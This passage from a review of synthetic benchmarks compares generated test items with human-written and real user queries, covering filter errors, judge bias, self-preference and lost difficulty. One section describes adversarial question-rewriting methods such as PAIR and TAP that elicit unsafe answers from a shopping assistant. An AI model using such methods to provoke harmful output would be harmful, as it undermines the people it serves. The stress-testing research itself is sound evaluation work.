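| 90% copies of one conversation | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| Only copies of one conversation | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

A set containing only copies of one conversation has almost perfect precision, so a filter that checks each item for closeness to real data would accept every copy. The Vendi score reveals the duplication, but it also more than doubles when a model rewrites most of the words, even though the answers have drifted far from the real ones. A builder who tracks only precision or only the Vendi score can therefore raise it while making the set worse.

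Simple text comparisons are also misleading. Giving the generator more real conversations as examples steadily raised its vocabulary overlap with the real set, from 0.39 with no examples to 0.68 with five. But going from one example to three lowered recall, even though overlap kept rising and precision improved. Showing randomly chosen examples instead of the same five each time raised recall for final answers from 0.52 to 0.71, and precision from 0.37 to 0.47. The company could rotate its seed queries this way at no extra cost.

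The validity judge was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. On 100 synthetic conversations, its agreement with human labels was 0.61 on the same chance-corrected scale as before. This is respectable, but it doesn't show how well the judge performs on real conversations. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on mathematical reasoning, found a substantial gap between the judges' performance on synthetic solutions and on real student work.

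The paper also shows that changing the generator's settings can shift scores substantially. On the real conversations, three test agents succeeded 100%, 64% and 96% of the time. On conversations that one model generated at a low temperature (a setting that controls randomness), they scored 100%, 56% and 64%. At a higher temperature, they scored 100%, 32% and 30%, so the two weaker agents swapped ranks. Higher temperatures generally improved recall and reduced precision. A builder who raises the temperature to cover more kinds of query may therefore add a large synthetic bias.

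### Refilling categories cut to 10%

One experiment in *SynAE* closely resembles the company's problem. Wang and colleagues chose half of the attraction types in the tourist conversations, including culture and sport, and discarded 90% of the conversations about them. They then tried to restore the balance.

The quick method, relabelling, replaced a keyword in an existing request, for example changing "art attractions" to "sporting attractions". The alternative generated new conversations with NVIDIA's NeMo, a commercial tool for synthetic data, running on one of three language models. Each score below averages several measures, rescaled so that 1 is best.

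| Set | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After discarding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Relabelled | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Generated with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Generated with Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Generated with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The original set had a diversity of 0.72, so generation with GPT-4o-mini restored nearly all of it while keeping the other two scores high. Relabelling made many conversations incoherent, because a user could ask for sporting attractions and the assistant would still offer museums or concerts. Yet it spread attraction types most evenly. The rarest type made up 8.7% of the relabelled set and 6.1% of the GPT-4o-mini set, so someone who only counted items per category would have preferred relabelling.

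The smaller models' conversations were just as valid as GPT-4o-mini's but much less like the real ones, which is a reason to check fidelity separately from validity.

The thinned-out set gets a perfect fidelity score of 1.00, which suggests that it was compared with the conversations that remained, not with the discarded ones. If so, the 0.94 score shows that the new sport conversations fit in with the remaining data, little of which was about sport. The scores are also averages over the whole set, and they don't show whether an agent would succeed equally often on the generated sport conversations and the discarded real ones. The score for a rare category depends on that.

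### Failure discovery against realism in PQR

A builder may want items that expose failures, but the easiest ones to find are often strange. *PQR* is a method for finding natural-sounding questions that a shopping assistant answers unhelpfully. It alternates between two steps. One rewrites individual questions with typos, synonyms, personas or a different tone. The other revises the generator's prompt, using feedback on which questions caused failures and which sounded artificial.

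Lu and colleagues compared it with four earlier methods on an assistant covering 100 products. PAIR and TAP rewrite individual questions, while ACE and GEPA revise the prompt. Dissimilarity in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity between questions, so higher values mean more variety.

| Source of questions | Unhelpful answers | Realism, judges (1–5) | Realism, people (1–3) | Dissimilarity |
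|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 32% | 1.83 | 1.51 | 0.58 |
| TAP | 33% | 2.31 | 1.55 | 0.56 |
| ACE | 40% | 2.66 | 1.66 | 0.43 |
| GEPA | 46% | 3.81 | 2.24 | 0.36 |
| *PQR* | 56% | 3.66 | 2.50 | 0.55 |
| Real shoppers | Not given | 4.51 | 2.69 | 0.53 |

Rewriting produced varied but unnatural questions, and revising the prompt produced more natural but repetitive ones. Combining the steps produced questions about as varied as those of real shoppers and found the most failures, so greater realism did not mean finding fewer failures here. For example, an ordinary shopper who asks two things at once can easily get an answer to only one.

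For unsafe answers, the two goals did conflict. PAIR triggered them with 23% of its questions but had a realism score of 1.74, while *PQR* reached 18% with a score of 4.36. Lu and colleagues explain that unsafe answers more often come from adversarial or unnatural questions. A strict realism filter could therefore remove the most revealing items from a safety category. That is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure how the assistant handles ordinary customers, but not if it is meant to measure how it handles people trying to misuse it, whose real queries may look just as contrived.

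The judges' realism scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. This is high enough to separate PAIR from *PQR*, but it was measured on questions from methods that differ widely in quality. A filter has to sort items from a single generator, which is harder. The judges ranked the two closest methods, GEPA and *PQR*, in the opposite order from the human reviewers, who ranked *PQR* higher.

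### K-Bench and the missing references

In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) test chatbots on mental health conversations with simulated patients. To check the patients' realism, they compared them with real users from 50 voice conversations with a support chatbot called Amanda. They split the real users' 1,151 turns into 1,658 chunks of about 20 words, split the simulated patients' turns the same way, and compared the embeddings of the two sets.

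The distance from synthetic chunks to their nearest real neighbours was between 0.40 and 0.49, depending on which of four language models played the patient. Two measures of the distance between the whole synthetic and real collections were low, and Vowels and colleagues conclude that the patients are realistic. But it is hard to say whether 0.40 is small without knowing the same distance between two groups of real conversations.

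The more serious gap is in the categories that *K-Bench* is meant to test. Of its 200 patient profiles, 160 involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The real conversations include none of these, because the original studies did not allow people who presented with such risks to continue. Vowels and colleagues therefore compared only the no-risk conversations. The check supports the realism of how the simulated patients talk in general, but provides no direct evidence about how they disclose a risk. Many rare categories have this problem, because the shortage of real examples that leads builders to generate items also leaves the filter without references.

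Checking short chunks may also miss faults that show only in longer texts. In a test by Aperstein and Apartsin, a judge model told real course reviews from synthetic ones with 93% accuracy when it saw whole reviews, but only 60% with single sentences. Weak signs added up over a review, and some were visible only across sentences. For example, the synthetic reviews balanced praise and complaint far more often than real ones did, because the generator had chosen each opinion independently. For the spreadsheet category, this means checking the whole conversation and its files, not only the opening message.

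### A worked example of filter errors

Real queries often lack the qualities that a careful reviewer looks for. University students in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* often typed a single phrase. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which tests models that build web pages, used a judge model to filter a pool of naturalistic queries, and single-phrase prompts with no clear definition were among the main types it rejected. Rejecting them made sense because a grader cannot score a page if nobody knows what it should do, but a benchmark that leaves them out no longer tests how a model handles vague requests.

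Suppose the company generates 1,000 spreadsheet conflicts, of which 600 are realistic. Of the realistic ones, 200 are terse, such as "which one is right". The filter passes half of the terse items, 95% of the other realistic ones and 30% of the unrealistic ones.

| Candidates | Number | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic and terse | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Other realistic | 400 | 380 | 20 |
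| Unrealistic | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The filter halves the share of unrealistic items, from 40% to 20%, so it works by the usual standard. But it also reduces the share of terse items among the realistic ones from 33% to 21%.

Suppose the assistant succeeds on 40% of terse realistic items, 80% of other realistic items and 90% of unrealistic items, which tend to spell everything out. It would then score 66.7% on all 600 realistic candidates, 76.0% on the unfiltered set and 75.3% on the filtered set. The filter removes 70% of the unrealistic items but reduces the overestimate by less than a tenth, because it also removes many of the hard realistic items. Even a filter that rejected every unrealistic item would give a score of 71.7% if it still removed as many terse realistic ones.

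Scoring held-out real queries would reveal the problem. If the filter treats real queries like the realistic candidates, it rejects one in five. The chance that every query passes is then about 1% with 20 queries and about 11% with ten. The company could loosen the cut-off for short messages, or give each surviving terse item a weight of 1.9 (0.95/0.50) to restore the original proportions.

The right weight is hard to estimate from a few real queries. If five of ten real terse queries pass, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 24% to 76%, so the weight could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 4. A common category with 500 real queries would give a much narrower range, and its builder would have seen enough terse messages to know that they are normal. With only a handful of real queries for comparison, a builder can easily mistake a realistic but unusual query for a badly generated one.

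### Realism rules written without real data

A builder can make the same mistake with rules applied to a whole dataset. In *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to revise synthetic patient records that they judged too sparse and too repetitive. The records were for testing AI agents that find gaps in care, such as overdue blood tests. The researchers had summary statistics from an operational set of patients for comparison.

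| Measure | Original | Revised | Operational data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 79% | 72% | 67% |
| Rows with a definite outcome | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| Patients without any definite outcome | 39% | 3% | 30% |
| Descriptions that begin with one of the three most common first words | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The first two measures moved towards the operational data. The other two moved well past it or away from it, because many real patients have no definite outcomes and the real descriptions are just as repetitive. On the paper's combined comparison with the operational data, the average gap rose from 9.7 to 30.7. Bazgir and colleagues argue that internal realism and closeness to a particular source are different goals, and one set of summary statistics may not represent every hospital. Still, it is hard to call a dataset more realistic when it has lost features of real data.

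Real records also had far more gaps than the synthetic benchmark. Race was unknown for 65% of the real records and language for 64%. The existing quality checks on one of the pipeline's main tasks would not have caught any of this, since every version passed them, including one the researchers had deliberately made unrealistic.

### One model family generating and filtering

A judge model may rate text as realistic because it resembles the judge's own output. If the generator comes from the same family, the filter can favour that family's style and reject queries written more like those of real users. In its main experiments, *Amalgam* used Qwen3 8B both to write the records and to rate their realism. When Kapenekakis and colleagues tested four generators with Qwen3 8B as the only judge, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B scored best. Qwen3 8B may have scored well because it is a good generator or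 because it favoured its own output, and this design cannot separate the two explanations. Scoring held-out real records does not resolve this, because a judge with this bias might also give real records low scores.

One remedy is to use judges from several developers. Lu and colleagues averaged scores from GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models so that no single model family decided the result, although their main generator was also a GPT model. As with judges that grade answers, averaging doesn't remove a bias that all three share, such as expecting users to write full sentences. *Cookie-Bench* has a second model recheck some of the queries its judge accepted. This can catch queries the judge should have rejected, but it can't recover realistic ones the judge rejected by mistake.

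Aperstein and Apartsin tested whether using a generator and filter from the same provider had distorted the filter's judgments. The filter checked whether each review supported its labels, which is a narrower question than realism. Its agreement with human labels was 0.56. They repeated the check with a Gemini model, which reached 0.62, and with two open-weight models, which did about as well. The shared provider therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the results much in this task. Realism is less clearly defined, so a preference for familiar style could have more influence on a realism filter.

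Revising prompts until a judge stops objecting may remove only the signs of synthetic text that this judge notices. Aperstein and Apartsin ran three cycles of realism checks with judge models, changing the generator's instructions between cycles to remove recurring signs of synthetic text. They acknowledge that this improved the prompts but did not make the synthetic reviews indistinguishable from real ones to a strong detector. Builders who revise prompts this way should keep another judge and some real items out of the process until the final measurement.

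People can check for both kinds of error by reading the items the filter rejected as well as those it accepted. In the worked example, a random sample of 50 rejected items would contain about 15 realistic ones, and 12 or 13 of those would be terse. Someone who knows the company's users would spot the pattern within an hour, without collecting more real queries.

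## Side-by-side comparisons: synthetic against human-written test sets

A synthetic test set can pass every filter and still give the wrong score. Where a task already has a human-written test set, researchers can check for this by generating a synthetic set for the same task, running the same systems on both, and comparing the scores, the rankings and the difficulty of the items. The human-written set serves as the reference, although people wrote many of these sets on request and only a few come from real users.

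### Rank agreement and score agreement

Suppose the company tests five assistants on a human-written set of spreadsheet tasks and on a generated one, with these invented results:

| Assistant | Human-written set | Generated set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 88% |
| B | 62% | 85% |
| C | 55% | 81% |
| D | 48% | 79% |
| E | 40% | 74% |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both test sets rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Both sets rank all ten pairs of the five assistants in the same order, so τ is 1. Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks themselves, is also 1. Even Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores, is 0.99, because a constant shift or change of scale doesn't affect it.

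Yet every score on the generated set is 18 to 34 points too high. If the company requires a success rate of 75%, four assistants pass on the generated set and none on the human-written one. The gap between A and B also shrinks from 8 points on the human-written set to 3 on the generated set. With separate items for each assistant, detecting the smaller gap would take about 2,030 items per assistant instead of about 550.

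*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks, and reports score agreement as well as rank agreement. Its measures include the average error (26.4 points in this example), the direction of the error (upwards) and the spread (0.46), which is the standard deviation of the systems' scores on the new set divided by that on the reference.

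### Loss of difficulty

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests. CondaQA has questions about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP has questions that require counting, comparing or arithmetic. Both include edited versions of items to test whether a model detects a small change.

The instructions written for human annotators produced mostly invalid questions, so the researchers wrote new prompts. The model wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed a series of filters. One of them then checked a sample against the original guidelines and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

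Sixteen language-technology researchers also compared generated and human-written material without knowing which was which. They rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones, and often preferred the generated material. Gill and colleagues think this is because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

The difficulty comparison includes only valid generated items for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score out of 100 for DROP.

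| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The DROP results resemble the invented example. The two sets rank the models identically, but every model scores 17 to 24 points higher on the generated set. On CondaQA, scores rise by only 7 points on average, but the ranking changes so much that GPT-4o moves from last to first and τ is −0.2. Some of that change could be chance. Based on the percentages, each set appears to have just under 120 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points.

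The generated items were clearly harder on only one measure. CondaQA groups each passage with its edited versions and counts how often a model answers a question correctly for the whole group. Llama did this for 51% of the human-written groups but only 36% of the generated ones.

Requiring people to agree on the answers may have removed some hard questions from the generated sets, which would exaggerate the difference. But the human-written tests had been public for years. If the models had seen them in training, those tests would look easier than they are, and the true loss of difficulty would be larger than measured.

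A builder can deliberately recover some of the difficulty. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) generated questions and answers from a list of subject areas, without using existing items. They compared 1,500 of these items with 1,500 from Mintaka, a human-written set of general-knowledge questions. A judge model rated answers from 1 to 10, and the paper reports rating differences as percentages of 10 points.

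With the basic method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.6% higher on the English synthetic set than on the real one. Removing similar items cut the excess to 9.7%. The researchers then had a model rewrite the questions to be harder and kept only those that a judge rated difficult enough, which cut the excess to 5.7%. For Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, the excess was still 10.9%. The easier synthetic questions so helped the weaker model more, and narrowed the gap between the two models from 2.5 points to 2.0.

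In Italian, Gemini scored 5.8% higher on the final set than on the real questions, and Llama scored only 0.7% higher. Llama's difference was small because its answers were less accurate than on the real questions but more relevant. With a machine translation of the English Mintaka questions, the difference fell to 2.3% for Gemini and was about the same size for Llama, at −0.8%. Altering real items may therefore preserve their difficulty better than writing new ones, although these results cover only two models and one dataset. Gemini models also wrote the questions and judged the answers, and the stronger of the two tested systems was a Gemini model.

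The remaining excess in *STELLAR-E* is modest, and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) also found a fairly small difference. It compared 48 human-made and 48 synthetic items in which a model grades a mathematical proof. Models' agreement with the correct grades was 0.07 lower on the human-made items, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and results on the two sets correlated at 0.89.

### When rankings carry over

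TREC, the series of search-engine evaluations, mixed real and synthetic queries in its 2023 Deep Learning track. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2023 Deep Learning Track*, started from 1,000 random web passages and removed more than a fifth of them based on GPT-4's ratings of how well each made sense on its own. GPT-4 then wrote one query for each remaining passage, and T5, a much smaller model, wrote 100 for each. They chose 250 T5 queries that matched earlier human queries in length and in the number of words shared with a relevant passage. They used the GPT-4 queries from the same 250 passages without matching them to human queries.

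Professional assessors discarded queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant results. They kept 13 of 48 T5 queries, 18 of 49 GPT-4 queries and 51 of 147 real queries. Because they also rejected most of the real queries, much of the rejection had nothing to do with queries being synthetic. The GPT-4 queries they kept averaged 10.7 words, compared with 5.8 for the real ones.

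The rankings of 35 search systems on the 31 synthetic queries and on the 51 real queries had a Kendall's τ of 0.85, so they disagreed on about 45 of the 595 pairs of systems. That is good agreement for so few queries. But many pairs were easy to order because the systems' main scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.70, and all the systems came from five research groups, which often submitted several variants of one design.

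*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) ranked 31 of these systems on synthetic queries and compared the result with their ranking on real, human-judged queries. The method of deciding which passages were relevant mattered far more than who wrote the query. Agreement between the rankings was 0.82 when people judged the passages for the synthetic queries and 0.86 when GPT-4 did, but only 0.16 when the passage used to write the query was the only one counted as relevant. Other passages can answer the same query, and a good search system may find those first. Builders who generate items from documents may still be tempted to count only the source passage, because the document provides a ready-made answer key.

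GPT-4's judgments preserved the ranking even though they matched human judgments poorly one by one, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26. But they raised the scores. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, fitted a statistical model to the same data and found that using GPT-4 as the judge raised search quality scores by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using a query written by GPT-4 raised them by about 0.06. The effect of the judge may explain why Craswell and colleagues, who used human judgments, found T5's queries harder than real ones, while the 2024 analysis described its fully synthetic collections as easier.

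Agreement also depends on which part of a system changes. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes the answer from the best matches. The study used four human-made sets of about 100 questions each, two of them from real users of a software company's internal assistants. GPT-4o generated 100 questions to match each set, with no filtering.

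In one experiment, the researchers kept the language model the same and varied how many document excerpts the system retrieved and whether excerpts had to meet a minimum similarity. The average τ across datasets was 0.84 when they scored answers with BLEU, a word-overlap measure, and 0.67 with two other measures. With only four settings to rank, swapping two adjacent settings lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, and a random ranking would agree at least that well 17% of the time. A single τ is therefore weak evidence, and the case for synthetic questions here depends on similar results across several datasets.

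In the other experiment, the researchers kept retrieval the same and compared five language models. Rankings on the synthetic and human sets often disagreed, and some values of τ were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that models differ more in style than retrieval settings do, so the wording of a question affects them unequally. GPT-4o was also one of the models compared.

Even for retrieval, the top excerpt was usually enough to answer the synthetic questions, whereas a system limited to one excerpt did clearly worse on most of the human sets. A generator that writes each question from a single document will tend to produce questions that a single document can answer, so for spreadsheet conflicts it needs both files as input.

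Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report better agreement between language models' rankings on synthetic and human-written questions in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They took 100 passages from each of six question-answering datasets and had a model list the topics in each passage, then write a difficult question on each topic. The models under test answered without seeing the passage. With multiple-choice questions pooled from five generators, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.97, while the Pearson correlation between scores was 0.75.

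The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first uses each model's average over all six datasets and the second treats every dataset separately. Averaging removes much of the disagreement, so 0.97 says little about how well the method ranks models in one category. Results also varied widely between generators:

| Generator | Spearman, rankings | Pearson, scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.79 |
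| Five generators pooled | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.40 |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek link this to question length, since some generators included so much detail that the question helped the model find the answer. They had asked the generators for self-contained questions, which encouraged the extra detail.

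Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the human-written questions from five of the six datasets to make them self-contained and added wrong options for multiple choice. This probably made the human-written and synthetic sets more alike, and it may have helped Llama 4 Maverick rank as the best generator.

### Whether generators favour their own family

A model may do unusually well on items it wrote. Raw scores cannot show this, because one generator's items may simply be easier for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same set. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own set minus the ratio on a human-made set:

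self-bias = (own score / reference average) on its own set − (own score / reference average) on the human set

Across seven models, the bias averaged 0.103 for math and 0.058 for language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a bias of 0.103 amounts to about 6 points, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

To find the cause of the bias, the researchers changed one part of the test set at a time. For math, the bias was 0.021 when each model reworded human questions, 0.025 when it answered its own questions but the keys were written independently, and 0.092 when it answered human questions graded with its own keys. The answer keys, where models repeat their own mistakes, therefore accounted for most of the bias. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators in part of this experiment. The company's scripted answer keys should prevent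 much of this bias.

*Silencer* also tests remedies. The generators share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and see one another's answers before settling each key. The final set then pools items from several generators, with more weight on those whose results agree best with the pool. These are the results for math, with BenchMaker as the generation method:

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made set |
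|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With corrections to topics, wording and keys | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With pooling as well | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Pooling items from five generators accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, probably because each model wrote only about a fifth of the items, which diluted its bias. Across all tasks and methods, the full procedure cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and used about 30% more tokens.

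Correct answer keys do not entirely remove the problem. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara and translate them into English. An independent program scored the translations without an answer key. Among the three models, each still ranked an average of 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. When each model also judged the translations, this advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

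Xu and colleagues trace this to repetitive writing in languages the models know less well. Choosing the most varied quarter of each model's texts reduced the bias. They describe self-bias in a separate test with open-ended requests as near zero in English and Korean. That matches the results for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba.

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use online software tools, found no overall self-preference. Models scored on average 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family than on the rest, but the differences for individual models ranged from −19.0 to +28.2 points. These are raw scores, so they partly reflect how hard each family's tasks were. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the others. When its own family's tasks were left out, it no longer led the third-placed model.

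An average near zero therefore gives little reassurance about any particular model, as Tang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 show. If the test has to include models from the generator's family, a builder can recompute each model's score without the items its own family generated, as *DynamicMCPBench* does.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement over rankings comes from how far apart the systems are. Suppose a synthetic set overrates models by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between models. Even with unlimited items, it would put two models in the wrong order about 1% of the time if their true scores were 10 points apart, and 32% of the time if they were 2 points apart. The TREC systems covered a wide range, while a company choosing between two leading models usually faces a gap closer to 2 points. Xu and colleagues likewise found that their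 three models ranked much weaker open-weight models consistently, with little bias except GPT-4.1's towards one of the weaker models.

Synthetic questions can test changes in retrieval settings reasonably well, because those changes mostly affect whether the system finds the right text. They test a change of language model less fully, because it affects how the system interprets a vague request and words its answer, and synthetic questions tend to be clearer than real ones.

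The studies also controlled difficulty in different ways. Gill and colleagues aimed for validity but ended up with easier items, TREC's organisers matched the T5 queries to human ones, and Sordo and colleagues asked for harder questions. A harder set is not necessarily better, because a low average score may just mean that many questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. *BenchBench* (2026), which compares models as benchmark writers, found that models that wrote more broken items also tended to write items that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62).

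### From common tasks to rare categories

Nearly all these comparisons cover common tasks, such as web search, school math and questions about Wikipedia passages, because a side-by-side test needs many human-written items and rare categories by definition have few.

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) comes closest to the company's problem. It tests how models handle flawed search results in company settings, and compares 27 naturally occurring conflicts between documents with 282 synthetic ones. On average, thirteen models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their scores for faithfulness, or keeping to what the documents say, were significantly lower on the synthetic conflicts (0.68) than on the natural ones (0.83).

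The paper treats the non-significant result as a sign that the synthetic conflicts were as hard as the natural ones, but it did not test for equivalence. The significance test also accounts only for variation among the 13 models, not for the choice of the 27 conflicts. For a single model, a recognition rate of 36% on 27 conflicts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Averaging over models removes little of this error if the same conflicts are hard for all of them. A different set of 27 conflicts could have produced a clear gap in either direction.

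These results come from common tasks, so we can only infer that they apply to spreadsheet conflicts. Generators may do worse in a rare category if they saw few examples of it in training, as Xu and colleagues' results for Bemba and Aymara suggest. But a category that is rare in one company's log can be common on the internet, as spreadsheet errors probably are.

The company can narrow the gap by running its own comparison on a neighbouring category. It has about 580 other spreadsheet queries, so it could generate an equal number of synthetic ones with the same method and run its assistant on both sets. If the items are independent and the success rate is near 70%, the difference in success rate would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with about 11 for the 20 real conflicts. A bias of 10 points would be easy to see, though the bias for conflicts could differ.

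## Observed use: synthetic queries against what people actually type

Some researchers have compared generated queries with ones that users typed into a live product or remembered needing to ask, rather than with test sets that people wrote on request.

### A university chatbot in Warsaw

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and paperwork at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. The chatbot had no users yet, so they surveyed students about questions they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

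| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share in the three largest categories | 37% | 59% |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about theses | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| No single page to retrieve | 0% | 49% |

A typical generated question asks which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. Students wrote things like "Timetable?".

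Nearly half of the students' questions had no answer on any single page in the collection, because they depended on the student's circumstances, needed live data or were too vague. The right response may be to ask for details or refer the student to staff. A generator that works from documents doesn't produce such questions, so the benchmark never tests whether a system responds that way.

Kucia and Gawlik used the other 165 questions to test three retrievers, the parts of the system that find relevant pages. Two compare only embeddings, and the third, a hybrid, also matches keywords. Each retriever's score is how often the right page was among its first five results.

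| Retriever | Generated | Students' | Drop (95% interval) | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, ChromaDB database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 29 points (22–37) | 0.33 s |
| Embeddings, Qdrant database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 30 points (23–38) | 1.57 s |
| Hybrid, Qdrant database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 37 points (29–44) | 2.70 s |

Someone choosing by the generated questions would pick the hybrid, which takes eight times as long as the fastest option and does no better on students' questions. Keyword matching helps with long questions that share many words with the page, but not with "Timetable?". On students' questions, the hybrid found about three fewer pages than embeddings alone on the same database. Kucia and Gawlik say the ranking reverses, but a difference this small could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the hybrid's advantage of nearly 5 points on generated questions didn't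 appear on real ones.

They also tested a fixed list that ignored the question and always returned the five pages students needed most. It scored 54.5% on the students' questions and 23.3% on the generated ones, and no retriever beat it. The list had an unfair advantage because they chose its pages after seeing the questions. Still, the result shows how much a score can depend on which topics people ask about.

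### Ruling out size and topic

The generated set was 11 times as large as the students' set of 165 questions, so Kucia and Gawlik checked whether size explained the gap. They drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions and scored the hybrid on each. The average stayed at 89.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and no sample scored below 82.4%. The hybrid's score on the students' questions was 52.7%, far below that range.

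The mix of topics supports the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap), a sample of 165 differed from the full generated set by 0.016 on average, while the full generated set differed from the students' questions by 0.203. A sample of 165 covered 93% of the generator's 17 categories, so generating more questions added few new kinds of request.

Differences in topic explain only part of the drop in retrieval. Kucia and Gawlik compared the two sets within each category and pooled the results using a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. The drop remained significant and appeared in six of the seven largest shared categories. The exception was class schedules, where students' broad keywords led straight to the main schedule page and the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

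The test treats every question as independent, although each student contributed between three and four on average. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than reported, but a drop of 29 points or more would still be clear if the variance doubled. The results come from one generator with default settings, and more careful prompts might have narrowed the gap.

### Category mix and the kind of query

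The Warsaw figures combine two differences between the generated set and the students' questions. The mix of categories differs, with thesis questions making up five times as large a share of the generated set. The kind of question within a category also differs.

Boosting rare categories deliberately changes the mix of queries. Weighting the category scores by traffic reverses that change but doesn't correct the second difference. If the company's assistant scores 15 points too high on generated spreadsheet conflicts, the weighted overall score is off by only 0.015 points, but the spreadsheet-conflict score, which the company generated the items to measure, is still 15 points too high.

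Weighting items within a category helps only if the generated set contains enough of the underrepresented kind of query. If half of real queries have one or two words but only 1% of generated ones do, about five items in a set of 500 would account for half the score.

Shortening the queries may not be enough either. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia's search assistant with 1,000 generated from the encyclopedia's articles. The generated queries averaged 21.5 words and the real ones 7.0, even though the generator had seen real queries as examples of style. A second model then rewrote the generated queries as keyword phrases averaging 6.5 words.

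The study compared an ordinary hybrid search with a slower method, in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for similar text. On real queries, the slower method raised the share with at least one source from 72.2% to 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 points. On the shortened queries, the gain was 32.9 points, so a builder who had matched query length would still have measured more than twice the real gain. Part of the remaining difference may come from topics, which the study did not hold constant.

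Hussain and Nielbo's headline comparison is less convincing. They write that generated queries suggest over 90% of searches need help from a language model, while real queries suggest 27.8%. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the ordinary search found nothing. By the same measure, no generated set exceeds 38%, because the ordinary search found sources for at least 623 of the 1,000 queries in every set.

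### What a generator knows that a user does not

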